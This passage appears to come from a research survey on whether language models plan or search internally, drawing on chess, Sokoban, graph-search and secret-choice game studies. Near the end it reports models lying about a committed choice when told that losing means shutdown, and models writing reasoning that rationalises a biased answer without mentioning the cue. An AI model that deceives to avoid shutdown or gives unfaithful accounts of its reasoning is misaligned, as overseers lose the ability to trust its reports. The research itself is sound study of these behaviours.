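The Haiku result remains the best evidence that a language model chooses a rhyming word before it writes the line, because it comes from the only one of these experiments that changed the word while keeping the sound and found that the middle of the line changed too. It has not been repeated at any scale. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters would be a natural model to try, since it already uses the line break. Researchers could collect many couplets, suppress the most likely rhyming word at the line break, and check whether the model switches to another word with the same sound and writes a different line to fit it.

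### A newer Claude model

Some evidence comes from Claude Opus 4.6, a much more recent model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method for describing activations in ordinary language. One network turns an activation into a paragraph, and another rebuilds the activation from that paragraph. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the paragraph must have captured much of the information in the original.

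Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, reports that the explanations for a simple couplet show Opus 4.6 planning to end it with "rabbit". According to a blog post on the work, *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, this was the carrot couplet again, and the activation came from the line break.

The finding suggests that a newer model has information about a specific word, not only its sound, at the line break. But a readable explanation, like a successful probe, doesn't show that the model uses this information. According to the blog post, the explanations can also contain false claims, and they depend on the layer. Editing them did change the model's output in some examples.

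The choice of couplet is also a problem. Anthropic published it in March 2025, including the ending "starving rabbit", and others have quoted it many times since, so Opus 4.6 may well have seen it in training. If so, "rabbit" could be readable at the line break because the model has memorized the couplet, and a newly written one would be a better test of planning.

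## Whether candidates are compared inside a single forward pass

When Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at a line break, it represents two candidates, but that experiment doesn't show that it compares them. A search generates candidates, evaluates them and selects among them. Selection is the easiest stage to find, because the softmax ranks every token on every forward pass. It is harder to tell whether the scores that enter the softmax come from working out where each candidate leads. The best evidence that a neural network can do this comes from networks that play games, where researchers know the options and can check which one is best, and the evidence for language models is much weaker.

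### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a conventional tree search. The network gives every legal move a probability, and the search uses those probabilities to decide which lines to explore. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the tree search. The network still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess with one forward pass per position. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can look for information about a move on the squares the move involves.

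Many chess positions need no look-ahead, so the researchers started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning line. They dropped those that a smaller version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, its activation at h4, where the third move lands, should affect its choice of the first move.

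To test this, they made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that affected Leela's choice far more than the weaker network's. They then patched activations from the changed position into the original run, one square and one layer at a time. At layer 10, patching the square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct move (the logarithm of p / (1 − p)) by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's square and the altered one, lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to take 50% down to 37%.

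One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Deleting that connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Deleting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. Other heads attend along the paths on which a knight, bishop or rook can move. Stopping the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's square lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. A simple probe identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

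This is strong evidence that Leela represents a later move and that this affects its choice of an earlier one. The experiments followed a single line of play, so they are not yet evidence of search. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether Leela compares several lines.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied that question using 609 puzzles in which two lines, A and B, are about equally good and Leela gives each first move a probability of about one half. Patching the square of the third move in line B often raised the odds of the first move in line A, and vice versa. Leela therefore seems to score each first move partly by the moves that follow it.

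Whether the model also compares the lines is less clear. Probabilities must sum to 1, so lowering one move's score automatically raises the other's probability. The two evaluations could therefore run independently until the softmax. That may still count as search under the definition used here, since the legal moves are the candidates, the continuations supply the evaluation and the softmax selects. But it would be a shallow search, and the experiment shows it for only two lines at a time.

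The mechanism may also be less general than the word "search" suggests. Cruz found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, though they were weak at that distance. The network also behaved differently in different kinds of puzzle. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, as when a pawn takes a sacrificed knight. Such puzzles made up 83% of Jenner and colleagues' set. A network with many specialised routines for sacrifices could produce these results without a procedure for exploring arbitrary lines, and Cruz says the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

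### When the look-ahead succeeds and the move is wrong

A network can also find a good move in an intermediate layer and then not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's final output stage to the activations after each layer to see which move the network would have played had it stopped there. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the final layer ranked a different move first. The network solved 23,601 puzzles that met the same criteria, so these failures are not rare.

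The look-ahead still worked in the puzzles the network failed. Patching the third move's square mattered, and so did the connection in layer 12. But the last layers increasingly favour safe moves, and the winning move in these puzzles is usually a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the failed puzzles. Evidence that a network has evaluated a candidate therefore doesn't establish that the evaluation decides the output.

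In the same measurements, Leela's entropy stayed roughly constant from layer to layer, while its ranking of the moves changed a great deal. The ranking had almost no correlation with the final one until the last few layers. Entropy would therefore reveal almost nothing about when the right move reached first place or dropped from it. If the network gradually eliminated candidates, entropy would be expected to fall.

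### A search in a box-pushing game

The most complete case comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push may make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of what its moves would do. They would call its behaviour planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

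Linear probes could predict, for every square of the board, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, the predicted directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' vectors to the activations to block the short route and mark the start of the long one. The player walked the long way in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer, and pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81%. With random vectors of similar size, the rates were 28% to 34% for walking and 4% to 32% for pushing.

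So the network acts on its plans. The evidence that it also evaluates them was mostly visual. In some levels, the decoded arrows first showed a shorter route that was blocked, then changed to a longer one that worked. The plans also became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for five steps before its first move, as one would expect if the extra computation extended a search.

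Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design, by reading its weights:

1. Each direction of movement has its own set of units, one for every square. A high value means that a box on that square will be pushed that way.
2. The network starts route fragments at the boxes and at the targets, and its weights extend them square by square from both ends.
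3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a fragment and erase its last few steps, so that another route can grow.
4. Where two routes leave the same square, the units for different directions suppress one another until only the stronger one remains.

These steps generate, evaluate and select candidates. The researchers tested the selection stage in a level with two equally good routes. Both routes were active at first, but the slightly stronger one shut the other down within two steps. When the researchers deleted the weights connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active.

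They also tested whether the network depends on the stored routes. Erasing the memory of the 59 sets of units that hold them cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 percentage points. Erasing a random 37 of those sets cut it by 41.3 points, compared with 10.5 points for the 37 sets that don't hold routes.

Even so, the evaluation is crude. It registers whether a route is blocked but not how long it is, even though in training the player loses points for every extra step. A textbook search program would compare the lengths, whereas this network usually takes the shorter route because that one connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it choose the longer of two routes.

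### What separates these networks from language models

The Sokoban network loops through its three layers three times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move, so it can keep extending a route while the player walks. A language model runs each layer once per token. It can attend to what it computed at earlier positions, but a result from a late layer can return to an early layer only through the tokens the model writes.

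Leela's network has no loop, but it learns to match how often a tree search visited each move. Its training therefore directly rewards it for anticipating what that search would find. Pretraining on text rewards a language model for predicting the next word, which the writer may have chosen without comparing alternatives.

The chessboard makes both problems easier. Each square has a fixed place in the network's activations, so the network can represent two routes in different places and extend them at the same time. A language model has no such fixed places for the possible continuations of a sentence. Leela's squares can also all attend to one another, whereas a token in a language model cannot attend to later tokens. Jenner and colleagues accordingly describe their result as an existence proof that allows no immediate conclusions about language models.

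### The argument from constant time

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues that language models cannot be doing principled reasoning when they produce a token, because they spend the same time on each one, whether it is the next word of a nursery rhyme or the next step of a difficult plan. Planning problems range from trivial ones to ones that no known method can solve once they grow large enough, and a program that really solves them has to run longer on the harder ones. He concludes that the models must be retrieving something that resembles an answer.

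The premise is nearly correct. Attention requires more computation as the text gets longer, but the number of layers stays the same, which limits how many steps within a forward pass can build on earlier ones. A model with a fixed number of layers therefore can't carry out an arbitrarily long search of dependent steps before writing a token.

But a search can run within a fixed limit. A chess program that looks only three moves ahead is still searching. The argument rules out a general solver inside one forward pass, but not a short search or one that handles many candidates at once.

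Saparov, Kim and He (2024) show in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* that a few layers can do a lot in parallel. They trained small transformers on directed graphs, sets of points joined by one-way links. Each prompt listed the links in random order and named a start and a goal, and the network had to output the next point on a path from the start to the goal. A network with only six layers learned to do this almost perfectly.

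The network explores paths in parallel rather than one after another. At each point, it stores the set of points that can be reached from there, and each layer merges these sets. In a chain from point 1 to point 17, the activation at point 1 initially stores only the link to point 2. The first merge adds point 3, because point 2 had stored that link. By then, point 3 has stored the way to point 5, so the second merge extends the reach of point 1 to 5, the third to 9 and the fourth to 17. Following the chain one link at a time would have taken 15 layers instead of four. The trained networks often merged smaller sets than they could have, so their reach grew more slowly.

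Jenner and colleagues mention a related case, in which Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) found that a small transformer trained to find paths in trees works backwards from the goal.

Both networks perform a search in the sense used here, though the one that merges sets does most of its computation on points that turn out not to matter. In that network, the candidates are neighbouring points, and the test is whether the goal is in a neighbour's set. The method works because many paths share the same links, so one stored set serves all of them. It would help much less if every candidate needed a separate calculation.

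### Learning to search is harder than searching

Training may not produce a search even when a transformer can represent one. Saparov and colleagues got good results only when they trained on carefully constructed examples. When they generated graphs at random, the goal was usually one or two steps away, and the network did badly on longer paths even when similar ones had appeared in training. A network trained on searches of up to 12 steps could handle 13 and 14 steps but no more.

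With the number of layers fixed at eight, the chance that a network learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Larger networks were no more likely to learn it on graphs of a given size. Letting networks write out their steps made the task easier to learn, but they still struggled as the graphs grew.

The researchers suggest that scaling alone will not produce robust search. They are extrapolating a long way from tiny networks trained only on graphs, and they allow that much larger models might behave differently. Their finding that a network learns to search when shortcuts fail on its training examples is more secure, and most text offers plenty of shortcuts.

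### How correct answers can teach a shortcut

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a task in which the usual way of training creates the shortcut. The task uses a path-star graph, in which several arms of equal length lead outwards from a central point. Given the links, the centre and the end of one arm, the model has to write the path from the centre to that end.

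Here is a small one with three arms:

- 5 → 2 → 8 → 1
- 5 → 9 → 4 → 6
- 5 → 3 → 7 → 0

The prompt lists the nine links in random order and asks for the path from 5 to 6, which is 5, 9, 4, 6. The only link into 6 comes from 4, and the only link into 4 comes from 9. A model that traces the path backwards in its activations can therefore write it forwards without a mistake, and without exploring all three arms.

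In ordinary training, however, the model sees the correct answer up to each token it has to predict:

| Answer so far | Next point | Simplest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | Trace the path back from 6 |
| 5, 9 | 4 | Find the link that starts with 9 |
| 5, 9, 4 | 6 | Find the link that starts with 4 |

For the last two points, the model only has to look up a link, which it quickly learns to do. For the first point, the lookup only narrows the options to 2, 9 and 3, because three links start with 5.

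Learning then stalls because little loss is left to remove. Suppose points are numbered from 0 to 99. A model that has learned nothing has a surprisal of about 6.6 bits for each of the three points, or 19.9 bits in total. Once it has learned the lookup, its surprisal is zero for the last two points and log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, for the first. Looking ahead could remove only those 1.58 bits. As with pre-caching, the losses at later tokens could in principle train the model to prepare at earlier ones, but here they have already fallen to zero.

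The remaining token is also hard to learn from. A model gets it right by tracing 6 back to 4 and 4 back to 9. If it has learned only one of those steps, it ends up at an arbitrary point, and its prediction is no better than if it had learned neither. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that training must therefore find the whole procedure at once, and that the number of procedures to try grows exponentially with the length of the arms.

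Their experiments agree with this account. They trained two transformers, one of them a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and a Mamba model, which has a different design. Each model fitted up to 200,000 training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, each found the right path about as often as if it had picked an arm at random, which is half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five. When given a randomly chosen first point, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

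Two changes to the training supported the explanation. When the models had to write the path backwards from the goal, every point became a simple lookup and they learned the task. The researchers also tried hiding the earlier part of the answer during training, which forced the models to predict the whole path from the graph. The models often couldn't learn this at all, but on some of the easier graphs they did, and they then got the first point right as well.

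The failure therefore comes from the training, not from an inability of transformers to represent the solution. Saparov and colleagues' networks handled star-shaped graphs well after training on their balanced examples. In those examples, the network had to predict only one point and was shown none of the answer. The examples also included goals at every distance, so the networks could probably learn short searches first and build on them. By contrast, every path-star graph in a given experiment had arms of the same length, so there were no easy cases to start from.

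A path-star graph also shows that a model can spread probability over several options without comparing them. A model that has learned only the lookup, and hasn't memorised particular graphs, does best to give 2, 9 and 3 a probability of one third each, so its output has an entropy of 1.58 bits. It has not examined any of the three routes, though someone who saw only the output might think it was weighing them. A model that traced the path back from 6 would give 9 a probability of 1, with an entropy of 0.

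### Pretrained language models

An early attempt to find look-ahead inside pretrained language models used Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which a program rearranges stacks of coloured blocks one at a time. Men, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Future*, fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, on prompts that gave the starting arrangement, the goal and the plan so far. The models had to fill in the colour of the next block. On the hardest problems, with six blocks and six steps, they completed the whole plan correctly 61% and 63% of the time.

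The researchers then took 400 problems that the models had solved and trained probes to predict the later steps. At the first step, a probe on the Llama model predicted the colour in the sixth step with an accuracy of 0.51, compared with about 0.17 for random guessing among six colours. Accuracy was higher for nearer steps.

The probe may be predicting the answer from information already in the prompt, as with the animals in children's stories. If the goal includes a grey block on top of a black one, stacking grey on black is a likely final move.

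Men and colleagues also looked for a causal effect. They hid the colours in all earlier steps from the model's attention, then made one step visible again and measured how much the probability of the correct next colour rose. At the sixth step, making the second step visible raised that probability by 0.24. They conclude that the model doesn't prepare only for the next step, as a greedy model would.

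The result does not support that conclusion. The second step specifies which block moved and where it went, and even a greedy planner needs that information to track where the blocks are now. To show look-ahead, the researchers would have had to change what an early activation represents about a later step without changing its record of past moves. The experiments also don't test whether the models considered more than one plan, since every problem in the test set had a single best solution.

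An informal experiment with two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, tested more directly whether a model can compare candidates without writing anything down. Each option was a short list of digits and a number giving the position of the digit to read. For example, option A might be the second digit of 3, 1, 2, option B the first digit of 2, 3, 1, and option C the third digit of 1, 2, 3. The values are 1, 2 and 3, so C is the largest.

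GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo both did best when they could reason in writing. When they had to answer with a single letter, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed, and GPT-4 Turbo had some success only if the instructions came before the options.

The order of the task and the options matters because it determines where the model can evaluate the options. If the task comes first, the model can compute the value of each option while reading it, using the same weights at each position, and only has to compare the stored values at the end. If the task comes after the options, the model has to evaluate all of them in the last few positions. Activations at one position pass through each layer only once, so evaluating five options there at the same time would take something like five copies of the same circuit. Training is unlikely to produce those copies when the model can use other positions instead.

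The experiment only weakly supports that explanation, though it is plausible. GPT-4 Turbo did almost as badly at reading off a single digit when the instructions came last, so its failure may have had little to do with comparing. Nobody had tuned the prompts, and much stronger models have since replaced both models tested. The result does suggest a better way to look for search in a current model. An experimenter could give it options it can easily evaluate one by one, find the value of each in the activations, and change one of them. If the model compares the options, its choice should switch exactly when the altered value exceeds the highest of the others.

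### Several paths in one vector

Like the model tested on mazes and Sudoku, some models feed their own activations back into the network, but they do this instead of writing out their reasoning. These activations are often called continuous thoughts. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) proves that a model can use them to search in parallel when deciding which of two points can be reached from a given start.

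In the path-star graph above, suppose the start is 5 and the possible answers are 6 and 11, a point that isn't connected to the graph. A model that writes its reasoning in words has to name one neighbour of 5 at each attempt. If it picks 2, it follows that arm to 1 and then has to start again. A continuous thought can be the sum of the vectors for 5, 2, 9 and 3. The next pass attends to the links that leave any of these points and adds 8, 4 and 7, and the one after that adds 1, 6 and 0. The vector now contains 6 and not 11, so the model answers 6. According to the proof, two layers are enough for this if the model can take as many steps as there are links in the longest of the graph's shortest paths.

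An ordinary next-token distribution only superficially resembles a set of paths that the model is exploring together. When a standard model gives 2, 9 and 3 a probability of one third each, the sampler draws one of them, and only that token enters the next forward pass as input. The model can still attend to its activations at the previous position, where traces of the other two may remain, but it does not receive the probabilities themselves.

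In the proof, the sum is part of a search because the layers extend every path in it and then check the result against the two possible answers. A model could hold the same sum without searching if it only turned the sum into three equal probabilities, as the lookup model does.

After the third step, the continuous thought contains all ten points of the graph, yet the model assigns nearly all of its output probability to one answer, so the output entropy is close to 0.

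## What behaviour shows about commitment and planning

Researchers have questioned models and compared their answers to test whether a model has made a choice it claims to have made, whether its written reasoning changes its answer, and whether that reasoning contains a search. The results are much weaker evidence about what happens inside a forward pass than about these three questions.

### Thinking of an object

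In Twenty Questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot playing the first role generates each answer to fit the earlier ones, instead of picking an object and sticking to it as a human player would. They describe all the objects that still fit as existing in "superposition", and each answer shrinks that set. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) compares this to a version of the game described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler, in which there is no object at the start and the questions gradually produce one.

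Shanahan and colleagues propose a simple test. Suppose the user gives up guessing and asks what the object is, and the chatbot says "a teapot". The user then regenerates that reply from the same conversation. If the chatbot had picked a teapot at the start, it should say "a teapot" every time, but they expect it to sometimes name a different object. They add that a chatbot could make a real choice by recording it in a hidden monologue, or in encoded form in the visible text.

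*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports a similar test on two open models, Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters) and Qwen 3.6 (27 billion). The prompt listed ten options and instructed the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When later asked about the choice, the models gave answers spread across all ten options. Every run had the same text up to "DONE" and therefore the same activations, so no run could contain a choice that the others lacked. When the prompt instead stated the secret choice, for example option 8, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. The models can therefore retain a secret choice that is already in their context, but they have nowhere to store a new one privately in an ordinary chat.

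*Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It* (2025) proposes a test based on the output distribution. If a chatbot has secretly chosen rock, paper or scissors, its probabilities should concentrate on one of the three, giving an entropy close to zero rather than the 1.58 bits of an even split. A model that always prefers "rock" would also have low entropy, so low entropy alone doesn't prove that the model has made a choice. The paper rules out fixed preferences by requiring that a choice not be determined by the visible text. In an ordinary chat without hidden reasoning, the visible text determines every activation, so none meets this requirement.

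### Ten probabilities that should add up to one

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models with a number-guessing game. Each conversation contained an instruction to think of an integer from 1 to 10, an acknowledgement that the model had done so, and a single question asking whether the number was, say, 7. They ran 200 conversations for each of the ten numbers.

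A player who picks a number before hearing the question and answers honestly says yes to 7 exactly as often as they pick 7. The same holds for the other numbers, so

P(yes to 1) + … + P(yes to 10) = P(picks 1) + … + P(picks 10) = 1

The table shows this sum for seven of the models.

| Model | Sum of "yes" probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 0.205 |
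| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.640 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.980 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1.085 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 1.195 |

The sum was below 0.05 for 11 of the 17 models, several of which never said yes to any number.

The sum for o3-mini is 0.205. A player who fixed a number in advance and answered honestly would not produce this, so o3-mini either fixed no number or did not always answer honestly, and the sum doesn't show which. Huang and colleagues favour the explanation that it never fixed a number and says no because most guesses in such a game are wrong. But it may instead settle on 7 every time and deny it in four conversations out of five, perhaps because the instructions told it not to reveal the number.

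Models sometimes deny a choice they have already made. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had models play Twenty Questions and write down their chosen object in every reply. They then copied the conversation several times and asked about a different object in each copy. With no incentive to lie, no model denied all the objects. When the prompt said that losing would mean being shut down, Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters denied every object, including the one it had written down, in 42% of games, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 27%.

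A sum close to 1 doesn't show that a model has made a choice either. The August version of GPT-4o said yes to 7 in 60.5% of conversations, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%, and rarely to any other number. At these rates, if a user asked about each of the ten numbers in a separate copy of one conversation, exactly one copy would say yes 49% of the time, none would 24% of the time, and at least two would 27% of the time. An honest player with a fixed number would give exactly one yes every time. The sum was also 2.18 for numbers up to 3 and 0.08 for numbers up to 20, so the value near 1 for numbers up to 10 is probably a coincidence.

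### Contradictions and consistency in longer games

A longer game gives a model without a fixed choice more chances to contradict itself. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) had four open models choose a secret word and respond to guessed letters. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation. In one copy they asked the model for its word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the letters so far. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the rest. Models that could see only the public conversation passed in 2% to 12% of games. When they could also see their hidden reasoning from earlier turns, they passed in 82% to 98%, because they could write the word there and read it later.

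Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) report in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* that some newer interfaces keep this reasoning between turns. Whether a chatbot can commit to a secret therefore depends on the product as well as the model. In November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls and Cows against ChatGPT Voice. The host thinks of a five-digit number with no repeated digits and, after each guess, says how many of the guessed digits are in the right place and how many are in the number but in the wrong place. A program tracked which of the 27,216 possible numbers still fitted the answers.

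In all five games, ChatGPT claimed to have a number but contradicted itself between its fourth and seventh answers. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number. When the researchers guessed that number, ChatGPT said that only two digits were in the right place.

Such failures don't prove that a model has no fixed choice, because a model with one can still make mistakes. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o think of an object and answer up to 250 comparisons, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. It stayed consistent to the end in 13.5% of games. This rose only to 21% when the prompt stated the object at every step, and to 27.5% when the prompt also gave the correct rankings by weight, size and so on. They conclude that the main difficulty is remembering the object. But most games still failed when the prompt stated the object, so errors in the comparisons may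 matter more.

Perfect consistency would not prove that a host had chosen a secret number either. Kocakir and Ugurdag describe a host that has no secret. Before each answer, it draws a new number from those that fit its earlier answers, then responds as if that number were the secret. This host never contradicts itself, and in simulations its games lasted 5.92 guesses on average, the same as an honest host's. A user can rule it out only if something fixes the number before the first guess. Kocakir and Ugurdag suggest having a program outside the model pick the number and publish a coded fingerprint of it, which the user can check when the game ends.

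### Answers that come before the reasoning

The choices in these games are arbitrary. For ordinary questions, it matters more in practice whether written reasoning produces the answer or justifies one the model would have given anyway.

Turpin and colleagues reported in 2023 that models biased towards a wrong answer often wrote reasoning that rationalised it. For example, if the correct option is A in every worked example in a prompt, the model may choose A for a question whose answer is C and argue for A without mentioning the pattern. Maar and colleagues cite this as evidence of planning. On their reading, the model must already be considering the suggested answer (forward planning), and it writes the reasoning to lead to that answer (backward planning).

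That is plausible, but the suggestion stays in the prompt while the model writes, so it could bias each sentence a little towards A without the model settling on A in advance. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to change an early representation of the answer and see whether the argument changed too.

More recent tests measure how often models mention such influences. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention the cues that swayed them more often than other models do. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged a hint in 74.8% of the responses that the hint had influenced, compared with 39% in an earlier test. The newer test used more explicit hints and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement, and the model may have changed. These rates don't show when a model settled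 on its answer, because it can mention a hint after settling, or be swayed gradually and never mention it.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, measured timing more directly. They made a model answer with no reasoning, then cut off its reasoning after each sentence and made it answer at once. For Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, the answer changed in only 32% of queries on average. After the last change, the model wrote about 760 more tokens of reasoning. A rule for stopping early saved about 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by 2%.

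The average combines tasks with very different results. The answer almost never changed when the model only had to choose a tool, but it changed in about half of the multiple-choice questions. On multiple-choice and numerical tasks, the answer also flipped briefly about three times per question. Datta and colleagues smoothed out these flips when looking for lasting changes.

A forced answer shows what the model would say if it had to stop, but the model may not have settled on that answer. Someone who guesses that 17 × 24 is 408 and then works it out on paper gives the same answer twice, but the working is still a check. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the paper's title. The results do show that much of the reasoning rarely affects the answer.

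Experiments on activations suggest that both kinds occur. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes use a model's activations to predict whether it would call a tool, before it had written any reasoning. Steering the activations along a direction they had found reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the model's reasoning then often justified the new choice.

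By contrast, *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) used artificial two-step reasoning problems with several possible answers. At the end of the prompt, a probe identified the eventual answer 17.8% of the time, about the same as chance (18.0%). Another probe might have done better, so this doesn't prove the reasoning was necessary. The wording of a request can easily lead a model to favour a tool, but a two-step problem may have no obvious answer until the model has worked through it.

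### Search written out as text

Written reasoning often lists options and considers where each one leads, so researchers can look for signs of search in it without examining the model's internals. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, using a version of four-in-a-row in which players can place a piece on any empty square of a board with four rows and nine columns. The researchers ran a tournament between 27 models and analysed 9,696 reasoning texts from the 14 models whose full reasoning they could see.

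GPT-5 turned each text into a tree. The first level contains every move the model considered making, the second contains the opponent's replies it mentioned, and so on. For 140 texts that a person also converted, GPT-5's tree was identical to the person's in 75% of cases, and most of the others differed by a single move.

The trees were shallow, with the deepest line in a text averaging 1.8 moves and model averages ranging from 1 to 3.5. Earlier research estimated a depth of 4 to 6 moves for human players, but inferred it from the moves they chose, so the figures are not directly comparable. Models that considered more first moves won more often, and depth did not predict wins once the researchers controlled for breadth. This is weak evidence that depth is useless, because there were only 14 models and depth and breadth rose together.

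Chen and colleagues tested whether the deeper moves influenced the choice by comparing two ways of predicting it. Both value a board with the same formula, which is based on features such as three pieces in a row. The myopic method values only the board right after each first move. The full-tree method values the boards at the ends of the lines and works back, assuming that each player picks the best option for themselves.

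Suppose a model considers moves A and B:

| | Value right after the move | Value after the opponent's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Move A | 5 | −3 |
| Move B | 2 | 1 |

The myopic method predicts A, because 5 is more than 2. The full-tree method predicts B, because 1 is more than −3.

The myopic method predicted moves better than the full-tree method for every model with enough data. It alone was right on 1,236 turns, while the full-tree method alone was right on 512. The researchers also fitted a method that could give deeper boards any weight from none to full, and the best weight was close to zero for every model.

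They then deleted parts of three models' reasoning and had each model choose again. Deleting only the final decision changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. Also deleting every paragraph about the chosen move changed it in 32% to 60% of turns, depending on the model, but deleting the longest discussion of a rejected move had almost no effect. When they restored only the paragraphs in which the model looked one move ahead, the move changed in 2.5% to 4.5% of turns. Restoring the paragraphs in which it looked further ahead lowered that rate by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

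The written reasoning therefore affects the move, but the deletions do not fully establish that the models ignore deep look-ahead. A paragraph such as "so this move wins by force" mentions only the first move and would probably count as shallow, even if the model reached that conclusion by looking several moves ahead. Restoring that paragraph would also restore the result of the deeper analysis. The full-tree method may also predict badly because the texts leave out important replies. Still, the myopic method did better for every model, which is striking.

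Choosing the best of several first moves is still a search, though a shallow one that the model does in its written output. The trees don't show whether the model also compares moves within a forward pass.

### What solving a puzzle shows

Many claims about whether language models can plan are based on whether they solve puzzles. One standard test is the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame until they are in order. In 2025, four language models attempted it without code or other tools. Feedback on their mistakes helped some of them, though they often took long detours. When a separate program supplied the valid moves, none of the four solved any puzzles. The models tended to lose track of the tiles, go in loops or choose moves that brought them no closer to the goal.

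Much stronger models have since replaced these four, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The failures also did not show that the four models never search internally. Solving a position can take as many as 31 moves. A model could compare options two moves ahead in every forward pass and still fail, because two moves is not far enough or because it tracks one tile's position incorrectly. It could also look ahead correctly and still choose another move, as Leela did on some chess puzzles.

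Success would not show internal search either. Many people solve the 8-puzzle by completing the top row, then the left column, and then rotating the last tiles into place. A model could apply this method from memory without comparing alternatives. It could also write out a search, as in four-in-a-row. If it is allowed to use code, a short program can check all 181,440 solvable positions almost instantly, outside the network.

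Huang and colleagues' last experiment shows how much it helps a model to write out its reasoning. They adapted a magic trick in which the player thinks of four numbers, then copies, moves and discards them as instructed. The last remaining number always equals one that the player set aside earlier. A model succeeded if it gave the same value for both. Without written reasoning, the best model succeeded in 26% of trials, and most models succeeded in less than 10%. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, succeeded in all 150.

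The perfect score shows that R1 can follow the steps in writing, or perhaps that it recognises the trick. A model that answered 7 to both questions would also pass, without tracking any numbers.

A model that solved a new kind of puzzle without writing out any steps might be applying a general method it had learned, so evidence of a search would have to come from its activations.

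## Why training for reward lowers entropy

Post-trained models usually write with much lower entropy than the base models they come from. This drop is poor evidence that post-training turns a text predictor into an agent that follows a plan, because rewarding some outputs over others narrows the next-token distribution even in a model that cannot look ahead. Post-training may well increase planning, and that could also lower entropy, since a model that represents the end of its answer early has fewer suitable words to choose from leading up to it.

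### Phrases that recur across samples

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) made an early case for the planning explanation in *Predicting vs. Acting*. They compared base models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families with versions trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward is based on people's preferences between answers. These models are now old, but later studies still cite the argument.

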